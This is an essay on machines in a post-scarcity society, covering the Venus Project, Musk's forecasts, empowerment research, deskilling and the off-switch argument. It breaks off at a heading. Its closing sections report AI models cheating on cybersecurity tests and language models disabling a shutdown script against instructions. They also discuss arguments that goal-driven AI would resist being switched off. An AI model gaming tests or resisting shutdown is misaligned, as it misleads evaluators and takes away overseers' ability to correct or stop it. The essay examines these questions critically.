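# Machines in a post-scarcity society: tools under human control or controllers of human life

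## The promise of abundance through machines and the fear that goes with it

The hope that machines could free people from labour is at least as old as Greek philosophy. In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle described the slave as a living instrument, in contrast to a lifeless one such as a ship's rudder. He then imagined tools that needed no hand to guide them, such as a shuttle that wove and a plectrum that played the lyre, and compared them to the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which walked into the assembly of the gods by themselves. If every tool could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", then "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves".

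Aristotle imagined the self-moving shuttle to show why households needed slaves, not to propose a plan, and he went on to defend slavery as natural. Much of the later argument about machines depends on the difference between obeying and anticipating. A tool that obeys acts only when ordered, while one that anticipates has to work out what its owner wants before the owner speaks. It may guess wrong, or the owner may stop giving orders because the guesses are good enough. The distinction is sharper in William Ellis's translation of Aristotle, in which the tool acts on command or "from a preconception of its master's will".

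The modern name for the condition he imagined is post-scarcity. In a post-scarcity society, machines produce most goods with little human labour, and everyone can have those goods free or nearly free. The term is slightly too strong, because land, status and attention stay scarce however good the machines become, and somebody or something still has to decide who gets them. Factories can turn out a house for everybody, but the houses can't all stand on the same headland. Not everyone can be the most admired violinist in the city, and a teacher or a friend has only so many hours in a day to give to other people.

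### Fresco's world without money

The fullest plan for a post-scarcity society came from Jacque Fresco (1916–2017), an American industrial designer and inventor. He and his associate Roxanne Meadows built a 22-acre research centre in Venus, Florida, and he named his organisation, the Venus Project, after the town. Some of his ideas came from the Technocracy movement, whose members proposed in the 1930s that engineers should replace politicians in running the North American economy and that units of energy should replace prices. Fresco kept the movement's emphasis on engineering and its hostility to money, but in his plan the engineers would eventually stop governing too.

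He called his proposal a resource-based economy. The Venus Project explained in a list of questions and answers from before 2018 that all the Earth's resources would be the common heritage of its people, and everyone would have goods and services without money, credit, barter or debt. It argued that if all the money in the world vanished overnight but the topsoil, factories and skilled people remained, people could still build whatever they needed. It concluded that what poor people lack is access to resources, and that money only stands between them and those resources.

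In daily life this would work something like a lending library for everything. A visitor to Yellowstone could take a camera from one distribution centre and return it to another. At home people would order from a screen, and an automated system would deliver to the door. A computerised inventory would link the centres with the factories and match production to demand. *Designing the Future* (Fresco, 2007) adds probes in the soil of the farm belt, which would continuously monitor the water table and nutrients so that the system could respond without human intervention. Factories, transport and public health would work in the same way, and linked computer centres would serve as the "brain and nervous system" of world civilisation. Fresco uses the term "cybernation" for this joining of computers to production, in which machines sense, decide and act.

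The Venus Project's plan is weakest on the things that stay scarce. When asked what would happen if people wanted more than was available, the project cited the American war economy, which began the Second World War with about 600 first-class fighting aircraft and went on to build 90,000 a year. That is a fair answer for goods that can be manufactured, such as aircraft, but not for a particular piece of land. Fresco wrote that people could have prefabricated homes wherever they liked, on mountaintops or remote islands, but he gave no rule for what happens when two households want the same mountaintop.

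### Four claims about the machines

People who heard the plan often asked whether the machines would end up in charge. Fresco and his organisation answered many times, and their answers amount to four claims.

The Venus Project described machines as extensions of human capability that would enhance people's lives without making society "subservient to machines." An extension enlarges what a person can do while the person still directs it, and the project's examples fit that description well. Nobody gets angry at a washing machine for fear that it might take over. People also don't object to an excavator that spares thousands from digging by hand, unless they lose income because of it, and that complaint would no longer apply in a world without wages.

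They also said that machines will not take over. "Machines will not take over, but they will eventually be assigned the tasks", the organisation wrote. Fresco similarly said that machines can easily replace humans in government and in running world affairs, but he called this "the gradual transfer of decision-making to machine intelligence" rather than a takeover. He argued separately that no machine has ever planned to hurt anyone. His position is consistent: he denied that machines would seize control against the will of the people who direct them, but he predicted, and welcomed, that people would deliberately give machines authority over decisions. This will reassure readers who fear a revolt, but it does little for those who fear ending up without a say.

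The Venus Project's boldest claim is that no technical elite would decide the direction of society. Asked who would make the decisions, it answered, "No one does." Decisions would follow from the newest technology and from the Earth's carrying capacity, the load of people and activity that the planet can bear. Programmers and systems analysts would work during the transition, but they would not dictate policy and would live no better than anyone else. The organisation reasoned that money is the basis of most corruption, so people would have little to gain from power if everything were free. That may well hold for bribery, but it is less convincing for people who want power to serve a faith or a cause, or because they enjoy it. The organisation partly conceded this when it wrote that the real concern was people's abuse of technology.

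Computers would operate every physical thing in society, but they would not carry out surveillance of human beings, which the organisation called unnecessary and "socially offensive". Technology would never "dictate or monitor individuals' lives". Nobody watches how much water a person takes from a gushing spring, and abundance was supposed to make everything as plentiful as that water. Fresco likewise left personal life and preferences entirely to the individual. The claim covers both monitoring (collecting information that can be tied to an identifiable person) and governing (settling what a person may or can do), and a society could have either without the other.

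The promise of abundance through machines answers a real grievance, even if its circular cities and magnetic trains seem fanciful. The Venus Project pointed out that many employees already feel they enter a private dictatorship when they clock in. Most people spend much of their waking life taking orders because they need the wage. If machines did the work and everyone had access to what they made, this form of subjection would end, which no earlier political programme has achieved on a large scale.

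### The same authors on decisions and sensors

Fresco and his colleagues also wrote things that are hard to reconcile with the four claims, sometimes within the same answer.

The clearest inconsistency is over who makes decisions. In 2007 Fresco described giant machines that dig canals and build bridges on their own, and left people one role: "Human participation consists of selecting the desired ends." That role would barely justify calling the machines an "extension" of people. But when asked about computers as decision-makers, The Venus Project called it "doubtful" that people would play "any significant role in decision-making" in the latter part of the twenty-first century. Selecting the ends is surely a significant role, perhaps the most significant one, so the two statements conflict.

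One way to reconcile the two statements is to apply them to different periods, with people choosing the ends early on and machines doing so later. The promise that machines stay extensions would then hold only until around 2050, on the organisation's own timetable. Another way is to treat the forecast as a prediction rather than a recommendation. The answer on robots ends with a statement that it describes technological trends and takes no position on the ethics of human participation. But two paragraphs earlier, the same answer contains an urgent recommendation to use computers to process society's vital information and direct it for everyone's benefit.

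The Venus Project wrote that decisions can pass to the centre once computers have sensors "extended into all areas of the physical and social complex". Fresco wanted sensors in every conceivable location, linked through a worldwide network. A probe that measures soil nutrients collects no information about people, but the "social complex" consists of people, and the inventory system was to provide a constant evaluation of "preferences and consumption". Anonymous totals might be enough for this, but neither Fresco nor The Venus Project said so, and any order delivered to a home must include an address.

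Fresco's best defence on both counts is probably that computers would manage things and leave people alone. But a system that allocates all the physical things in a society is bound to determine a good deal of what people can do, even if it never gives anyone an order. In one of his own examples, computers plan a new city, and the characteristics of the local population determine how many hospitals and schools the city gets and how the builders equip them. Those decisions also determine whether a woman with a rare illness can be treated near her family. The Venus Project itself described managing "environmental and human affairs" as essentially the function of government.

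### Abundance and control in Musk's forecasts

Fresco died before the present generation of AI systems, and for most of his life his plan could pass for science fiction. Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, now makes a similar forecast. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, Musk told an investment forum in Washington that money would become irrelevant in the same period. By July 2026 he had settled on the shorter end of that range. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the magazine's editor-in-chief, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He said the most likely outcome by 2036, short of a third world war, was "an age of amazing abundance" in which money would not matter. His reasoning is similar to Fresco's but relies on newer technology.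 He treats an economy as the production of goods and services, which would have almost no limit with enough AI to do the thinking and enough humanoid robots to do the physical work. People would then work for pleasure, as they now grow their own vegetables even though the shop sells better ones.

Musk disagrees with Fresco about control. When Beddoes asked whether humans would still be in charge in ten years, Musk thought it unlikely. He said the gap in intelligence between AI and humans would be far greater than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge. He called it "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would control an AI vastly smarter than he was, and said that control of companies would not really matter either once AI was in charge. He said people could try to make sure that the AI had good values and wanted them to be happy.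 When Beddoes reminded him that he had once said humans would at best be pet Labradors, he replied that Labradors are pretty happy creatures.

Musk's forecast does not carry much weight as a timetable. He sells both the AI and the robots, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". Fortune (2026) reported that people online quickly mocked his prediction about money. The remark about control is harder to attribute to salesmanship, since it is an odd thing for a vendor to volunteer. The chimpanzee comparison is only suggestive, because chimpanzees did not design human beings, choose what to train them on, or control their energy supply. The idea behind it is old, though. Aristotle held that whoever can foresee with the mind is by nature the master, and whoever can only carry out the plan with the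 body is by nature the slave. He used the principle to justify slavery, where it did great harm, and few people now accept it as a claim about who ought to rule. Musk more or less applies the same principle to machines as a prediction about who will rule.

Fresco and Musk both expect machines to produce nearly everything and make most of the important decisions, but they describe the result differently. Fresco called it an extension of human capability, while Musk says that humans will not be in control.

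### Four questions inside the word "control"

Part of the difficulty is that "control" covers several things that can come apart. A central heating system is enough to show it. The owner of a house picks a temperature of 20 degrees. The thermostat decides when the boiler fires. The owner can switch the whole thing off at the wall. And if the thermostat reports to its manufacturer, someone there can work out when the house is empty. Now let a landlord fix the temperature, or put the switch in a locked cupboard, or cut the data link. Each change alters one of these arrangements and leaves the rest as they were. For a whole society the corresponding questions are these:

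- Who sets the goals?
- Who makes the decisions?
- Who can stop the machine?
- Who is watched?

Fresco and Musk agree that machines would make the decisions. Fresco gave two answers about the machines' goals, and Musk hopes those goals will be good. The question of stopping the machines gets the least attention of the four. Fresco described computers that shut down automatically when a part fails, and redundant systems that take over after an interruption. These are sensible protections against a breakdown, but they would not help people halt a system that is working as designed, and the redundancy might even get in their way. He also expected global society to become too complex for any group of humans to manage, so it is not obvious who would know when to stop the machines, or what would happen to the food supply if someone did. Musk, talking about AI progress in general, told The Economist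 that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all.

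## What it means for a machine to extend a person's abilities

When Fresco described machines as extensions of human capability, he took one side of an old argument. Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) gives both sides. The people of Erewhon, an imaginary country, destroyed most of their machines long ago, after a professor's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", persuaded them to. The professor argues from evolution. Anyone who had seen the young Earth as a hot, bare ball would have denied that conscious creatures could ever come out of it, so people should hesitate to deny that machines could become conscious. Machines already help to make other machines, which he counts as a kind of breeding. He grants that the parallel with living things is incomplete, but he thinks it close enough "to make us feel seriously uneasy about the future".

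A second Erewhonian writer answers that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. An umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, and Butler has the writer say of modern man, "His memory goes in his pocket-book." On this view, the Erewhonians mutilated themselves when they destroyed their machines. Some people also have more of these limbs than others. In Butler's comic example, a rich man who can hire a special train whenever he likes is a more highly organised creature than a poor man who has only his legs. But the writer also worries that the human body might wither once life stopped making demands on it. Butler had tried out both positions in the 1860s, in two articles for a New Zealand newspaper.

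The German philosopher Ernst Kapp developed the second view into a system in *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877). His theory of "organ projection" holds that people model their tools on their own organs, mostly without knowing it. In his account, the hammer is modelled on the forearm and fist, the hook on a bent finger, and the telegraph network on the nerves. The description of Fresco's computer centres as the "brain and nervous system" of world civilisation uses similar imagery. But Kapp's telegraph carried messages between people, who did the thinking. Fresco's centres would serve as the brain as well as the nerves, and it is not obvious what role that leaves for people.

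In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued seriously for the idea behind Butler's pocket-book, which was more or less a joke. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for her. They conclude that part of Otto's mind is in the notebook.

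"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he consults it constantly, can easily get at its contents, and automatically trusts what he finds there. The paper tentatively adds a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past and that the entry is there because he did. Other philosophers, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, objected that being closely connected to a mind does not make a thing part of it. The conditions are useful whoever is right. If the notebook began to write new entries overnight, Otto would still carry it everywhere and trust it, but it would no longer record only what he had judged to be true. A phone with an AI assistant can easily meet the first three conditions for someone who asks it things all day and accepts the answers at once. It fails the fourth, and she is less likely to notice this the more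 smoothly it meets the others.

### Extensions and delegates

A machine extends a person's abilities when the person directs what it does, whereas a machine acting as a delegate receives a goal and chooses the actions itself. A crane is a clear example of an extension because it supplies the strength while the driver controls every movement with levers. Some cranes automatically block a lift that would tip them over, but the driver still chooses the movements.

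The washing machine, which the Venus Project uses as a reassuring example, is a less clear case of a machine extending a person's abilities. Its owner chooses the clothes, the programme and when to start. The machine then works alone for an hour or two, and a modern one adjusts the water to the weight of the load. Strictly speaking, the owner has delegated a small task to it. This is harmless because the machine's choices are narrow, few people care when the drum drains, and anyone can check the result by looking at the clothes. The example therefore doesn't show that it would be harmless to let a system decide how many hospitals a city gets, where the choices are wide and people may need years to see what was wrong with them.

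An autopilot shows how people's control over a machine can shrink, even if the machine stays the same, when they get too little practice working without it. The crew enter the route and have full authority to disconnect the autopilot and fly the plane themselves at any time, so it looks like an extension of the pilots. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected itself, and the crew, now flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying the aircraft manually at that altitude.

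An AI agent that shops for someone is a delegate. A user might ask for a warm coat for under $150 and let the agent use her accounts. The agent then picks the shops, weighs warmth against looks and pays. Like the tool Aristotle imagined, it anticipates its owner's will, and some of its guesses concern things she may care about, such as how the factory treats its workers or whether a second-hand coat would do. If she had instead asked for three options and chosen one herself, the same software would have been much closer to an extension of her own abilities.

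*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. What users could know, see, stop and undo depended on how someone had set up the agent, rather than on the model inside it. All 12 kinds occurred at both low and high autonomy, but greater autonomy changed how far the harm spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, but few interfaces offered them. Extending a person's abilities and acting as their delegate are therefore best thought of as two ends of a scale. Designers decide where a machine sits on that scale, and they often let users choose only between the two ends.

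### Influence measured in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent can affect the world it perceives, meant to apply equally to a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a person with a bank account. They treated the world as a communication channel. A person sends a signal by acting and receives one by perceiving the state of the world some time later. The channel carries a lot of information if the later state depends heavily on what she did, and none if it would have been the same whatever she did.

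Let $A$ stand for her action (or sequence of actions) and $S$ for the later state as she perceives it. The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits that the state reveals about the action. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways she might choose her actions, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Because of the maximum, empowerment measures what she could do, regardless of what she actually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, illustrated this with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them the option of opening one later. They also showed that in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person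 can reach.

A woman with a free Saturday and no transport can stay at home or walk to the library, the market or her sister's house. These four reachable outcomes give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A self-driving car also puts the sea, the mountains, a concert hall and an old friend within reach, so she has eight outcomes, or $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A different machine brings her excellent food, music and medicine and keeps the house at a perfect temperature, but it also keeps her at home on Saturday whatever she asks for. She may be more comfortable than ever, but nothing she does makes any difference to her day, so she has only one outcome, or $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

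Partial interference reduces empowerment more than one might expect. If a machine follows her choice among the four outcomes half the time and otherwise picks one at random, she still gets what she chose on five Saturdays out of eight, because the random pick sometimes matches her choice. But her empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45, a loss of more than three-quarters.

The car in this example is a delegate. It chooses the route, the speed and when to brake, but it still raises her empowerment because where she ends up depends on where she asked to go. A person can hand over the steps without losing influence, as long as the machine's results still vary with what she wants. Fresco's defenders can fairly argue from this that a world in which machines did all the work could give people far more bits of empowerment than they have now, if what the machines did depended on people's choices.

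The measure counts outcomes regardless of their value, so a choice among eight colours of coat scores 3 bits while a choice between staying in a city and leaving it scores 1. Someone also has to decide which differences count as different states and how far ahead to look. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that the original measure makes no allowance for the limits of human reasoning, so it can count options that nobody could find or understand. It also leaves out whether people attain their goals and cannot combine the empowerment of several people. The paper proposes a new measure of human power to fill these gaps, using methods from the theory of voting and collective choice to combine the power of individuals.

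### Assistants that leave room for decisions

Despite those gaps, researchers have begun to train assistants to increase the empowerment of the people they help. The approach is attractive because the assistant does not have to guess what its user wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programs that suggest code while a person types. Programmers often accept a large block of suggested code and then lose time repairing the one part that rested on a wrong assumption. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the dull parts and stop when it reached a real decision.

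If a language model can easily predict what a programmer will type next, then typing it gives her little influence over the finished program, and she loses little by letting the assistant do it. The researchers therefore took existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and had a model estimate how likely the following text was. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation that stayed above a set likelihood, so it learned to stop where the text became hard to predict.

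Eighteen people then tried this assistant and an ordinary one on programming problems, without knowing which was which. Of these, 78% said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary one, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence that a machine can be more useful when it intervenes less, though it comes from a small group working on competition-style puzzles. Outside programming, predictability is also a doubtful guide to what a machine should write for someone. Most people could predict that a widower will write "I miss her" in a letter to his daughter, but he may still want to write it himself.

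A machine that helps one person can reduce another's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each had their own targets to reach. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level beside an assistant that moved at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training goal.

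Nothing in the training rewarded harm to the bystander. In some layouts the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stayed on top of the target. In others the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three turns. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise to eliminate. Assistants that had the same powers but aimed to maximise the user's empowerment did the least damage, at 27%. More capable machines were not always worse, and the choice of goal mattered most when they were capable.

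The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's goal. Among 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had harmed the bystander, the joint goal raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did noticeably worse. A grid of 25 squares is much simpler than a city, but it presents the hardest problem for Fresco's plan. When two households want the same mountaintop, a machine that helps one of them get it reduces what the other can do, so calling the machine an extension of human capability doesn't specify whose capability it extends.

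### What use does to judgement

Empowerment measures the options a person has, but a person can keep every option while losing the judgement to choose among them. Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether this happens. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined how well doctors find adenomas without AI after they get used to its help.

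The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The researchers, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked only at colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed these 1,443 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, when working without it. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

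The decline may have other causes. Nobody assigned the doctors at random to use AI or work without it, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

A later trial in Norway found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is slightly different from the Polish measure.

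| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Yuichi Mori was an author of both the Norwegian trial and the Polish study, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups. The Norwegian trial has the stronger design because its three phases were planned in advance and it followed each doctor through all of them. But the AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors even while they had it, which may mean that they never relied on it. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 30 procedures in the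 last phase. Together, the two studies suggest that deskilling is a real possibility but not inevitable.

A person can also lose a skill without losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses satellite navigation instead. She still knows where she is and goes where she wants. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma unaided is in a worse position than the navigator, because she needs that skill to tell when the machine is wrong.

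The four researchers, two of them at the AI company Anthropic, looked for these three kinds of harm in 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, another copy of the model read and rated the conversations. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next. Severe potential for distorting beliefs was the most common severe kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up some 40% of all use.

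Some individual cases are more troubling than the averages. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and the assistant supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. Some later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". On the original definition, these people lost no empowerment, since they could have sent any message they liked. But they let the assistant choose for them, and although it can write a better message than the sender would, much of the point of a romantic message is that the sender chose what to say.

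Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If developers train assistants on such ratings, they may reward them for taking over. The researchers allow a kinder reading, that people sometimes want to defer, as patients do to a doctor they trust. In ratings data from late 2024 to late 2025, the share of these conversations appeared to rise, though a change in who gives ratings could account for that. Two of the researchers were also studying their own company's product. The study's validation used a generous test, counting the automatic rater as agreeing with human raters when it came within one step on a four-step scale. The count of actual harm also misses people who act on bad advice and never report back, so the true rate is probably higher. Even so, most conversations showed no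 sign of disempowerment. Today's assistants seem not to interfere with most users' judgement most of the time, and to do the most damage when people ask them how to live.

### When the machine stops

The people discussed so far could still manage without the machine, if sometimes badly, but those in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) could not. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room. Vashti, a lecturer, has buttons for food, music, clothing and a hot bath, and she talks to thousands of acquaintances through a screen. She almost never goes out. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, has climbed to the surface on his own. When he tells her that the Machine is stopping, she thinks he is mad.

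The Machine breaks down slowly. The music develops a flaw, the bathwater begins to smell, and the beds fail to appear. People complain to a committee, which promises repairs, and then they get used to each defect and stop complaining. The system that repairs the Machine is also broken, and nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When it finally stops, the people underground die, including Vashti and Kuno, and only some outcasts on the surface survive. Vashti's buttons gave her several bits of empowerment over the next hour but none over whether she would live another year.

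Butler's professor had similarly estimated that people would be extinct within six weeks if they lost all their machines, their machine-made food and the knowledge of how to make more. A thoroughly automated society would lose that knowledge on its own if each generation learned a little less than the one before about how things work.

Questioners put this objection to The Venus Project. One asked what would happen three or ten generations on if the back-up systems failed and the population was "only poets and theoretical physicists". Another said that a fully automated society would leave people helpless when it collapsed. The organisation dismissed both worries as projections from the present, and blamed the second on films and books by authors who knew little about technology. It answered that everyone would be educated in the widest possible range of skills and "continuously engaged to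 handle 'what if' situations". If technology failed, it said, people "will be able to make bow and arrows" or do whatever else they needed to do to survive.

This answer is partly good. Forster's people perish largely because they despise practical knowledge, and a society could decide to prize it. Airlines similarly have pilots rehearse in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face. But the bow and arrow is a poor example. Hunting could feed a few bands of people in a forest, but not a circular city whose food arrives by automated transport. Its residents would need to know how to restart a water plant, or how to run a hospital while the inventory system is down. The Venus Project also expected society to outgrow the need for human participation in manufacturing and distribution, which is where people now learn such skills. The pilots of Flight 447 were trained, but they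 lacked practice at the particular task the autopilot left them with. To maintain that kind of practice, a resource-based economy would have to run some of its farms, waterworks and hospitals by hand for part of every year, and accept smaller harvests and longer queues during that time.

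## Whether machines could act against the people who direct them

A society that practised running its waterworks by hand could survive a machine that stopped. People who worry about a takeover have another case in mind, in which the machine keeps working but does something its directors never wanted. Fresco answered them in "Fear of Machines", the eighth chapter of *Designing the Future*. The chapter is little more than a page long, and its argument has three steps:

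- No machine has ever acted against people on its own, except in science fiction.
- People program machines and direct their use.
- So people have nothing to fear from machines except their misuse.

To support the first step, he pointed out that people dropped the bombs, released the nerve gas and ran the death camps, and that human error causes most car and aircraft accidents. If people and machines ever came into conflict, he wrote, people would start it.

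This was a mostly accurate description of the world in 2007. Machines had killed people by then. In 1979 the arm of an industrial robot struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. But the arm could not choose whether to hit him, so it would be odd to say that it acted against him. Human cruelty has killed many millions, so on the historical record people have more reason to fear generals than robots.

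The record of machines doing what people direct them to do covers cranes, washing machines and assembly robots, which had little or no choice about how to do their work. A crane, for example, could not have deceived its driver. This record is therefore poor evidence about a machine that is given a goal and left to choose how to reach it, since it may have thousands of options, including some that interfere with other people's property.

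The second step conflicts with the rest of the book. A few pages before the chapter on fear, Fresco described factories that robots design for other robots, and systems that are "self-programming by means of environmental feedback". His machines copy, repair and improve themselves, and his industrial robots communicate with one another and take suitable action "in the absence of human directives". People would have programmed only the first version of such a machine.

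A defender could reply that people would still write the rules by which the machine revises itself. Developers build AI systems in roughly this way now. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell how the model will behave just by reading those numbers. Dog breeders have a similar kind of control. They can produce a calm breed by choosing which dogs to mate, but they don't know everything in a dog that shapes its behaviour, and dogs of a calm breed still occasionally bite.

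The conclusion is harder to pin down because Fresco warned against the "misuse and misdirection" of machines. A tyrant who fires a missile misuses it, but misdirection could also cover an honest person who gives a machine a badly worded goal. If it covers every goal whose results surprise the person who set it, Fresco's claim is true but no longer reassuring, because any harm a machine does will count as human error by definition. The two problems also need different remedies, since abolishing money might stop a profiteer from misusing machines but wouldn't help a well-meaning engineer with no interest in profit who asks for the wrong thing.

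### The goal stated and the goal intended

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose term "cybernetics" gave rise to Fresco's "cybernation", had described this engineer's problem almost half a century earlier. In 1950 he warned that people might use machines to control other people. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) deals with machines that cause harm nobody intended.

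He began by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. People inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain subject to its makers. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). Its programmer specified which features of a position it should consider, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time the program paused to analyse its past games and changed the weight it gave each feature to fit the games it had won. Within 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer. Although the programmer had supplied the features and the method of learning, he could not have supplied the judgement the program used to beat him.

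A machine that outplays its maker is harmless as long as it pursues the result he wants. Wiener doubted that people could state the result they want. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then brings him £200 in consolation, because the machinery has killed the son. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In his military example, a machine learns from war games, and if the rules for scoring a victory differ from what the country wants, it may win under those rules and destroy the country. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire,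 "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener argued that the owner of the bottle factory might not notice the yard filling up in time, because machines work much faster than people can follow. He compared the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he gets no reliable signals about the position of his limbs. An owner with a working off switch is in the same condition if he cannot tell when to use it. The problem might be slightly worse in Fresco's world, which has no money. Nobody could go bankrupt there, so the warning would have to come from the inventory system, which is part of the machine.

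Wiener also thought that owners make incompatible demands, and like Aristotle he drew an analogy with slavery. Owners want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them but also subservient, and "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated duller Roman masters. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, whereas a machine has only the goals that its makers and its training give it, though these may not be the goals its makers intended.

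Developers now see the bottle factory problem on a small scale when they test AI systems. Test designers set one goal, usually a score, but intend another, usually an honest solution. In July 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that every model in one set of cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and the institute thought the details of training largely shaped the behaviour. This is partly good news, because developers can change how they train a model.

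### Why most goals give a reason to stay switched on

An owner who notices the bottles in time can still stop the factory, unless the machine prevents him. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the modern argument that it might do so to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even a robot indifferent to its own existence could have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off.

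For most goals, a robot does better by staying on than by being switched off. Suppose it can bring about nine different results while it is running, and a tenth, nothing at all, if someone switches it off. If its goal is a random ranking of these ten results, being off comes first only one time in ten. In the other nine cases, the robot does better by staying on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved results of this kind for a broad class of simplified worlds.

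Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was among those who disagreed. He argued that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody builds in a drive to preserve itself. The count is evidence against this only for a machine that pursues a random goal perfectly. Developers don't choose goals at random, and the systems they train are far from perfect at pursuing them. To resist, a machine also needs some representation of the fact that being stopped would prevent success, and a way to avoid being stopped. Some language models seem to have both, at least in tests. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research found that several models sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of easy problems, in some cases even though their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. The stakes were trivial, and the models may just have given too much weight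 to the instruction to finish the problems, but Omohundro's argument is about exactly that kind of instruction.

### Two incidents in July 2026

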